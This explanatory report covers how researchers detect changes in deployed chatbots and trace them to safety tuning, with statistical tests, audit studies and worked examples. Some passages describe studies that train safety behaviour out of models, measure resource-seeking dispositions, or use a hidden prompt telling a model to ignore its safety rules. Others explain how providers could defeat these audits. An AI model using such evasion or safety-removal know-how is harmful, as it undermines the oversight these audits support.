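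Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally produced unusually moving replies that people remembered. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never attracted a comparable following. Keeman and Keeman say this is because few consumers talked to o4-mini. That may be true, but they did not study what users remember, so their explanation about memorable replies remains a guess.

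The test can't show that users were wrong about warmth. All three models received a system prompt telling them to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how warm they are by default. The empathy score measures how well a reply recognises and reflects someone's feelings, and a reply can do that even if it sounds stiff or is a list of bullet points. Scores close to 9 also leave little room to distinguish a good reply from an exceptional one.

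The study has other limitations. No human experts checked the scores, and the scoring software belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded. The tests used the API and the smallest GPT-5 model, while most protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The study is useful evidence that newer models handle crises and advice differently, but it doesn't settle the complaint about coldness.

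In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It counted 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. OpenAI responded that the results did not reflect the improvements it made in early October, which included the safety update to GPT-5 Instant.

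That update also came two months after the first wave of #Keep4o protests, so it can't be why users found GPT-5 cold in August. OpenAI's tests later showed that the August version handled many difficult conversations badly. A model can evidently seem colder without being reliably safer, which is a reason not to treat coldness as a sign of safety tuning.

### Complaints that led to real faults

Two episodes at Anthropic show that users can notice a problem before the developer's tests detect it. In August 2025 people began to report worse replies from Claude. Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, but they kept coming, so it investigated and found three bugs in its serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how each bug affected users.

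The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine change in how traffic was distributed, it affected 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some people therefore got many poor replies in a row while others noticed nothing, and their contradictory reports could all have been accurate.

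Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5. Users then reported problems consistent with the same bug in Claude Opus 3, a much older model, and Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 as well. People who said their old model was behaving strangely were therefore probably right, although the cause had nothing to do with safety or retraining.

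Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

When Claude Code users complained again in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three changes in its products. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make replies faster. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added strict word limits to the system prompt. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20, and none affected the API.

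Anthropic added the word limits to Claude Code to prepare it for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and introduced them on the day it released that model. They also applied to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later tests, which removed lines from the prompt, showed that the instruction had lowered both Opus models' scores by about 3% on one evaluation. Someone who stayed with Opus 4.6 could therefore have noticed shorter replies and worse code on the day Opus 4.7 came out, because of an instruction meant for the newer model. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are intended for.

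Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were grounded in real problems but that the models were not to blame. Some users had good evidence. Stella Laurenzo, for example, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but that the symptoms match closely. Logs like these are much stronger evidence than an impression, because other people can check when the pattern began. But she couldn't have determined from them whether Anthropic had changed the weights, the prompt or the software.

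### What complaints can and cannot show

A complaint is most useful when it describes something specific and unusual. Thai characters in an English answer are very unlikely unless something has gone wrong, so even a few independent reports are strong evidence of a fault. A complaint that the model "feels colder" is weaker evidence, because some users will feel this about almost any model in any week. Anthropic says users helped it find the Claude Code problems by posting specific, reproducible examples.

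Chance alone leads many users to complain sincerely about a change that never happened. Suppose 10 million people use a model that has not changed, and each has a one in a thousand chance of getting an unusually bad run of replies in a given week. That week, about 10,000 people will have a real reason to suspect a change. Their examples can easily fill a forum, while the far larger number who noticed nothing have little reason to post.

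People who post about chatbots also differ from the average user. De Freitas notes that Reddit users choose to take part and are more likely to be heavy users, and that some may have fewer friends offline. They could be more likely to notice a real change because they know how the model usually responds, but also more upset by a trivial one. Their posts can show that a reaction happened, but not how common it is.

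Users' expectations can also affect whether they think a model has changed. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, so users knew they were talking to a new model and could look for differences. Luka gave no warning, so expectation can't explain the first reactions to Replika's restriction, though it may have influenced people who joined the discussion later. Blind comparisons, in which people rate replies without knowing which model wrote them, would remove much of this problem.

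Users also change their chatbots themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people who write instructions for a companion's behaviour to preserve the relationship, especially when a model update disrupts it. These instructions can make a new model resemble the old one and hide a real change. A forgotten instruction or a new entry in the chatbot's memory can also change its tone even if the developer has changed nothing. A new conversation with memory and custom instructions turned off is therefore a better test of whether the model has changed.

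Developers often release updates gradually or try them on a small group of users first, so two people who choose the same model on the same day can get different versions. If one says the model has changed and the other disagrees, both may be right. A particular user's model may also change on a different date from the announcement.

Asking a chatbot which version it is provides very little evidence, because a model can't look up its own weights. It answers from patterns learned in training and from the text the app supplies. If the system prompt names a model, the chatbot may simply repeat that name, which can be out of date. Without a system prompt, the model has to rely on its training, and most of its training text was written before it had a name.

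The model name that an API returns with each reply is better evidence, because the serving software supplies it. The name showed that Google had redirected its dated Gemini preview. But it wouldn't have revealed any of Anthropic's serving bugs, since it stayed correct while the replies got worse.

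## How can outside researchers detect that a model has changed?

Outside researchers can detect a change by comparing samples of a model's replies from before and after the suspected change. If the samples differ by more than chance would explain, something in the served system has changed. Researchers can do this without the weights or the developer's help, but they must collect the earlier sample while the older version is still available.

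In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou of Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including maths problems, programming, visual puzzles and sensitive questions. According to a summary titled *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered helpfully fell to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. Some headlines presented the study as evidence that ChatGPT was getting dumber, but in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to judge in general whether the models are getting better or worse.

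Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains their best example, a maths test that asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it wasn't. When Narayanan and Kapoor used 500 composite numbers instead, the apparent decline disappeared. Neither version was really working out the answer, so the change in GPT-4's guesses was not a loss of ability.

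Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost ability but agreed that behaviour had changed on certain prompts. Becoming colder or more cautious is a change in behaviour, so comparing the March and June versions was a sound basic method for detecting it. The comparison did not uncover a hidden change, however, because OpenAI offered the two versions as different snapshots. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an attempt to follow ChatGPT continuously instead, with daily and monthly tests drawn from 21 collections of questions.

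### Comparing refusal rates

Suppose a researcher sends a model 200 borderline prompts, such as questions about medicines that someone might ask for innocent or dangerous reasons, and it refuses 30 of them (15%). Three months later, she draws another 200 prompts from the same large collection, and the model refuses 52 (26%).

To see whether chance could explain the rise, she divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples. Across both samples the model refused 82 of 400 prompts, or 20.5%, so

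z = (0.26 − 0.15) / √(0.205 × 0.795 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.7

If the model had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about six times in 1,000. The gap is good evidence of a change but a poor measure of its size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

Smaller changes require far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 18%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs

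n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.03² ≈ 2,400

replies on each side. With only 200 on each side, a rise of about 11 points is the smallest she can expect to detect 80% of the time. If she finds no significant difference, the model may still have changed by several points.

These calculations treat every reply as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong when a researcher repeats the same prompts. Suppose she had sent 20 prompts, ten times each, on both occasions. Refusals again rise from 30 to 52, but 20 of the 22 extra refusals come from two prompts that the model used to answer every time and now always refuses. Two other prompts gain one refusal each, and the remaining 16 show no change.

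The model has clearly changed on those two prompts. But the researcher has learned little about borderline prompts in general, because she has tried only 20 of them. If she treats each prompt as one observation, the test statistic falls from 2.7 to about 1.6, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. Rewording a prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

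Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counts a question and its six paraphrases as one unit. He also runs a null test, in which he samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is close to zero. On questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than it needs, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A reported change of that size means little unless the researchers have done a similar check.

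Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so a short safety test can easily miss a real update. Asking more questions helps more than using a better language model to label the replies, because the labelling model caused only 2 to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models under test.

Whether a test detects a change can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies to the questions about resources were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A researcher who tests an older model only in its default mode could therefore miss a change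 that appears when someone shortens or disables its reasoning.

Comparisons of this kind have found a large shift in behaviour under one commercial model name. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can point to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Kaplan notes that the study did not state the smallest difference its measurement could detect.

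### Checking as replies arrive

A researcher who keeps repeating an ordinary statistical test will eventually get a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 438 false alarms a year. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this buildup, even when researchers check the result after every reply.

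The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. For each prompt, software scores the earlier model's reply and the current model's reply on some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. With b and b′ for the two scores, it then updates the gambler's money:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ, and ε is the amount of change the researcher will tolerate. If the model has changed by no more than ε, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore stop and report a change as soon as the gambler's money reaches $20. If it grows by 1% per prompt, that takes about 300 prompts.

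Richter and colleagues trained the safety behaviour out of three open-weight models and saved ten stages of each. With Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. In another experiment, they trained Llama on collections of ordinary tasks, and its replies became more toxic. The largest rise came from a collection that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and was greater than the rise in a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

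This method suits a question about personality better than most others, because the researcher chooses which behaviour to score. She could in principle score warmth, though Richter and colleagues tested only toxicity and translation quality. She needs a reliable scorer and the earlier model's replies to the same prompts. The test can miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances, such as when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase, and it will miss a change in any behaviour the scorer doesn't measure. A provider that recognised the test prompts could defeat the test by having the old version answer them.

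### Comparing whole replies

Researchers can also test for any difference in the text, without choosing a behaviour in advance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of replies could have come from the same probability distribution. For a closed model, researchers can compare replies from the same API with ones collected earlier.

Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of replies within each sample with the similarity between the samples:

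distance = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

E means the average, and the function k measures how similar two replies are. The replies x and x′ come from the first sample, y and y′ come from the second, and all four answer the same prompt. Gao and colleagues prefer a version of k that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.

Suppose a model used to answer a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and now gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the earlier model match with probability 0.68, two from the later model match with probability 0.5, and one from each match with probability 0.5. The distance between the two versions is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the model had not changed.

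The distance between two samples of replies will usually be slightly different from zero even when the model hasn't changed. To check whether chance could explain the distance, researchers can use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If hardly any of the shuffled versions give a distance as large as the original, they conclude that the samples came from different distributions.

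Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten replies to each. With 250 replies per model, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% across alterations such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark. It could also detect training on code in Llama 3 8B, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code. A test with neutral prompts can therefore reveal a safety update to an older model, but it can't show whether the update affected safety, tone or something else.

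In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

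Comparing text position by position can make a trivial difference look large. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' test to Mistral 7B on a Hugging Face service. The test detected a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and after the researchers restored it, the test detected a difference in about 21% of trials.

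A provider could also recognise the Wikipedia fragments and have the original model answer them, or return stored replies. Zhu and colleagues designed their own test to make this harder. They send 100 ordinary user messages to the API, once each, and generate 100 replies to each message on a trusted local copy of the model. They score every reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens. For each message, they calculate where the API's reply falls among the local ones, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.

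If both models are the same, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the n positions sorted from smallest to largest as r₁, r₂ and so on, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. They varied the share of swapped replies from none to all and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the altered model had a hidden prompt to ignore its safety rules, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for Gao and colleagues' method. It was much weaker at detecting compressed weights, scoring between 0.39 and 0.64 with 4 bits per weight. With 8 bits, it scored about 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, no better than its false-alarm rate.

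The researcher needs only 100 replies from the API, so the charges are low, but she has to generate another 10,000 locally. She also needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. A provider that knew the method could try to spot prompts likely to produce unusual rankings and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against such a provider.

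### Log probability tracking

Cost is a serious obstacle to regular monitoring. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities.

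The software sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in reply. The reply itself reveals very little, but the API also returns the log probabilities of between 5 and 20 candidate tokens. The software repeats the request, averages each token's log probability before and after the suspected change, and calculates

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

where n is the number of tokens that appeared in either sample. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

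To compare this method with others, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some on one to 512 real conversations, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The accuracy figures give the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
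|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking may be only slightly more accurate than the algebra questions, since their confidence intervals overlap, but it is far cheaper. It could also detect a change in a model after a single step of training on one conversation.

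All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because it alters a model much less than ordinary training does. LoRA would be even harder to detect if a developer applied it only to selected requests, because a prompt consisting of the letter "x" would probably never trigger it. Anthropic named this as an option for Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

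The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints of ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
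| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 endpoints, 34 involved open-weight models. Users might expect these models to be the most stable, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. But most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so the researchers had more chances to find changes there. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

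The monitoring found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot, between June and December 2025, a period that included the safety update to GPT-5 Instant and the start of safety routing in ChatGPT. In the same months, the researchers detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so the same model can behave differently depending on who serves it.

A small update to the OpenAI snapshot could still have gone unnoticed. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. These thresholds made the field monitoring much less sensitive than the laboratory test that detected a single step of training.

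The method also checks only the first token, so it can miss a change later in a reply, such as a tendency to stop sooner. A provider could defeat it by recognising the request and returning stored probabilities, or by no longer offering log probabilities. Providers may also stop allowing very short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which makes each check on OpenRouter more expensive.

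### Border inputs

Some of the same researchers later developed a method for APIs that return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two next words are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the weights can then switch the model's output from one word to the other.

Setting the temperature close to zero greatly strengthens this effect. If d is the difference between the scores the model gives the two words and T is the temperature, the probability of the first word is

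p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

When the two words' scores are equal, the probability p that the model chooses the first word is 0.5. If an update raises that word's score by 0.01, p rises only to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, and a researcher would need more than 600,000 replies from each version to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises p to 0.99995, a change that a handful of replies can show.

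To find border inputs, the software sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In theory, exact ties between answers should almost never happen, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and small fluctuations on the servers can change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs differ between models, so a researcher has to search again for each model she monitors.

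The software then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and later collects three more replies to each. It uses five inputs because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two replies to an input will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

In tests on altered open-weight models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected a Mistral 7B name to a different 14B model. This confirmation is valuable because the causes of most detected changes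 remain unknown.

A provider could block the method by fixing the temperature, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Astra, or by storing its replies to short prompts. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. Amazon's service did not return the reasoning on two endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight models, so the researchers couldn't see the first word the model produced.

### A test for relay services

Many people reach models through relay services, which resell access to several companies' models. A relay can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect this by asking a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which options they pick most differs from model to model.

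The test uses five such questions. A researcher first collects 1,000 answers to each from a trusted source and stores the totals as the model's fingerprint. To check a relay, she asks each question 50 times and compares the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those she would expect if both services had the same preferences. She then combines the five p-values:

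T = (1/5) × Σ tan(π × (0.5 − p))

This formula gives great weight to small p-values. If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. One question that the two models answer very differently is therefore enough to detect a change, even if they answer the others alike.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including closely related models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. For the four models they examined in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for the fingerprint. In simulations, ten answers per question were enough to identify the substitute from a list of candidates 99.9% of the time. The researchers could also estimate what share of requests a relay was diverting.

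A researcher could use the same procedure to check whether an older model has changed, by comparing it with its own fingerprint from several months earlier. But Miao and colleagues compared models with different names, so we don't know how well the test would detect a light safety update to one model.

The test also reacts strongly to changes in the system prompt. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but asked for answers in a particular style or format, DeepSeek's Flash model failed at least 99% of the checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of checks after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. A failed check therefore shows that the served system behaves differently. It doesn't show that the model has changed, since the model may be the same. A dishonest relay could also pass the test by recognising the five questions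 and sending only those to the genuine model.

### Why harmless changes set off sensitive tests

The most sensitive tests also detect changes that no user would notice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is processing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuate around a steady average for two weeks. Moving a model to new hardware can shift that average and make the test report a change even though the weights are identical.

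Border inputs can raise false alarms because a prompt on which two words are almost tied will amplify a small rounding difference as readily as a small update. Other false alarms come from the way a service handles text. On one Chutes endpoint, the words changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that providers should disclose even these changes, because any systematic difference can stop other researchers from reproducing a result. That is reasonable for scientific work, but an alarm caused by new chips is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether an old model's personality has become colder.

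Researchers can reduce false alarms by deciding in advance which differences to accept. Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with Llama at 32-bit and 16-bit precision and reported a problem only if the endpoint differed from both versions. This makes the test fairer to providers but less likely to detect a real change. Richter and colleagues set their tolerance by measuring how much Llama's scores varied when they changed only its sampling settings.

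As a control, researchers can also test an unchanged model on different hardware. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics chip, and their test found a difference in only 6 to 9% of trials, close to its intended false-positive rate of 5%. Kaplan found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so he did not count differences of that size as drift when he compared models across servers. Independent researchers can't run this control on GPT-4o because they don't have its weights.

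For a closed model, it makes sense to combine a cheap, sensitive test with a slower one that measures the behaviour in question. Checking log probabilities or border inputs every hour costs a few dollars a year at most. When these checks detect a change, researchers can pay for several thousand replies and compare their warmth and refusal rates with those of earlier replies. They have to collect the earlier replies in advance, because they can't sample the old version once the model has changed.

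## How can a change be traced to safety tuning?

After detecting a change in an older model's replies, researchers can attribute it to safety tuning only if they compare several kinds of conversation, in both the app and the API, and show that safety tuning explains the results better than the alternatives. Nobody appears to have published a complete study of this kind on a commercial model, but researchers have tested most of its parts separately.

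### Choosing prompts and measures

The researcher needs six groups of prompts: clearly harmful requests, borderline requests, emotional messages, neutral chat, creative writing, and plain tasks such as converting units. Safety tuning is most likely to target the first three groups, so she uses the other three to check whether it also affected the model's behaviour elsewhere. She sends each prompt several times before and after the suspected change, each time in a new conversation with memory and custom instructions turned off.

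Some prompts reveal much more about a model's style than others. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise which of eight models had written a reply. It was right about 95% of the time for advice and arguments, and 88% for creative writing, but only 36% when the models had to rewrite a given text. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A test that mostly uses rewriting tasks could therefore miss a change in style.

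Software can measure word count, hedging phrases per 100 words, and the share of replies with headings or bullet points. A judge has to assess refusals and warmth, and score each separately. Keeman and Keeman found opposite changes in crisis detection and advice safety, which a single safety score would have hidden.

Refusals can also distort the average warmth score. Suppose a model's answers score 7 out of 10 for warmth and its refusals score 3. If refusals rise from 10% to 30% of replies, average warmth falls from 6.6 to 5.8, although neither the answers nor the refusals have become colder. The researcher should also compare warmth on only those prompts that the model answered both times.

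Judges should score the replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or when. If the judge is a language model, the same version must score every reply. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to successive versions of three judge models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between them. Someone who scored June's replies with one version and October's with the next could easily mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model. The simplest solution is to keep the June replies, score both sets together in October, and have people rate a sample as a check.

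These measures cover only the changes the researcher thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find others. One language model reads 20 pairs of replies to related prompts and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. Another then uses that description to judge new replies that aren't labelled by version. The researchers keep the description only if it separates the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions they tested.

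In one experiment, researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B. The edited model began to drift into unrelated talk about Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union and became more likely to justify harm, but a conventional yes-or-no personality test showed almost no shift. The comparison method found no differences on personality prompts after a much narrower change, which suggests that it doesn't routinely produce false differences. It can still miss rare behaviour, and its findings depend on the prompts.

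### What each cause should change

With both sets of replies, the researcher can compare the results with the pattern that each cause should produce.

| Cause | Prompts that should change | Where the change should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety router | Sensitive messages only | App |
| Edited system prompt | Any group, depending on the new instructions | App |
| New classifier | Harmful and borderline requests, plus some false alarms | App, API or both |
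| New weights after safety tuning | Mainly sensitive messages, possibly neutral chat and creative writing too | Wherever the developer uses the new weights |
| Successor under the old name | All groups, with replies that match the successor's | Wherever the developer redirected the name |
| Fault in the serving software | Any group, often with odd errors | Affected servers only |

A change in neutral chat that appears in both the app and the API suggests new weights, because neither a safety router nor an edit to the app's system prompt should cause it. A change that appears only in the app could also come from new weights. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in March 2025, the update would have looked like a system prompt edit to a researcher comparing the app with an unchanged API snapshot.

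The app and the API can also behave differently when neither has recently changed. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through both. They used a fresh browser profile for each trial, disabled personalisation and submitted matching questions within seconds of each other. The models' average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API, so a researcher who tested only the API would have underestimated how often the app's version sides with the user.

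For five of the models, the Stanford researchers also added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests. This reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the app and the API may not have used the same weights, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

The researcher should therefore look at how the gap between the app and the API changes over time, rather than its size on one day. If refusals rise from 12% to 20% in the app and from 9% to 10% in the API, the gap grows from 3 percentage points to 10. The extra 7 points probably come from something that changed only in the app.

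### A worked example of convergence

To test whether an older model has moved towards its successor, the researcher needs a measure of the distance between their styles. One option is to average each feature of style, such as length or hedging, over all of a model's replies and calculate

D = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / sᵢ

Here m is the number of features, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' averages for feature i, and sᵢ is that feature's standard deviation in the first round of replies. If D is 0.40, the models differ by an average of 0.40 standard deviations per feature.

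A researcher measures the older model's distance from a fixed snapshot of its successor before and after the suspected update. As a control, she does the same for another old snapshot whose weights have not changed.

| Distance from the successor | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Frozen control | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The control's small movement must come from something other than new weights, such as chance or a change in the serving software. Subtracting it gives the adjusted shift:

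(0.40 − 0.25) − (0.41 − 0.40) = 0.14

The older model has closed about a third of the original distance, if resampling the prompts shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

This method is called difference-in-differences. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses it to estimate how much a model's forecasting score benefits from having seen the answers in training. The control and the model under test can start at different levels, but outside influences have to affect both equally, and researchers can't fully check this. An open-weight model on the researcher's own computer is certain to stay unchanged, but a change to the developer's servers wouldn't affect it. A dated snapshot from the same developer is more likely to share those servers, but the researcher has to trust the developer not to change its weights.

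An adjusted shift of 0.14 would still not prove that anyone had retrained the older model, because routing could also explain it. If a router sent 37.5% of the messages to the successor, the original distance of 0.40 would fall to 0.25. She can check for this by looking at individual replies. Routing should produce a mixture of replies in the old style and replies in the successor's, whereas retraining is more likely to move many replies part of the way towards the successor's style.

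The older model may also have become more like chatbots in general. If its distance from an unrelated company's model has fallen about as much as its distance from the successor, she has little reason to single out the successor. She should also measure how far the older model has moved from its own earlier version. If that distance is 0.16, nearly all of the movement was towards the successor. If it is 0.50, the model changed mostly in other ways and only incidentally ended up somewhat closer.

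Even if new weights did cause the convergence, the developer may have trained them for a purpose other than safety. DeepSeek, for example, gave V3 the writing style of R1 to improve its Chinese prose. Safety updates often arrive with other changes, and outsiders can't separate the effects of each from the replies alone.

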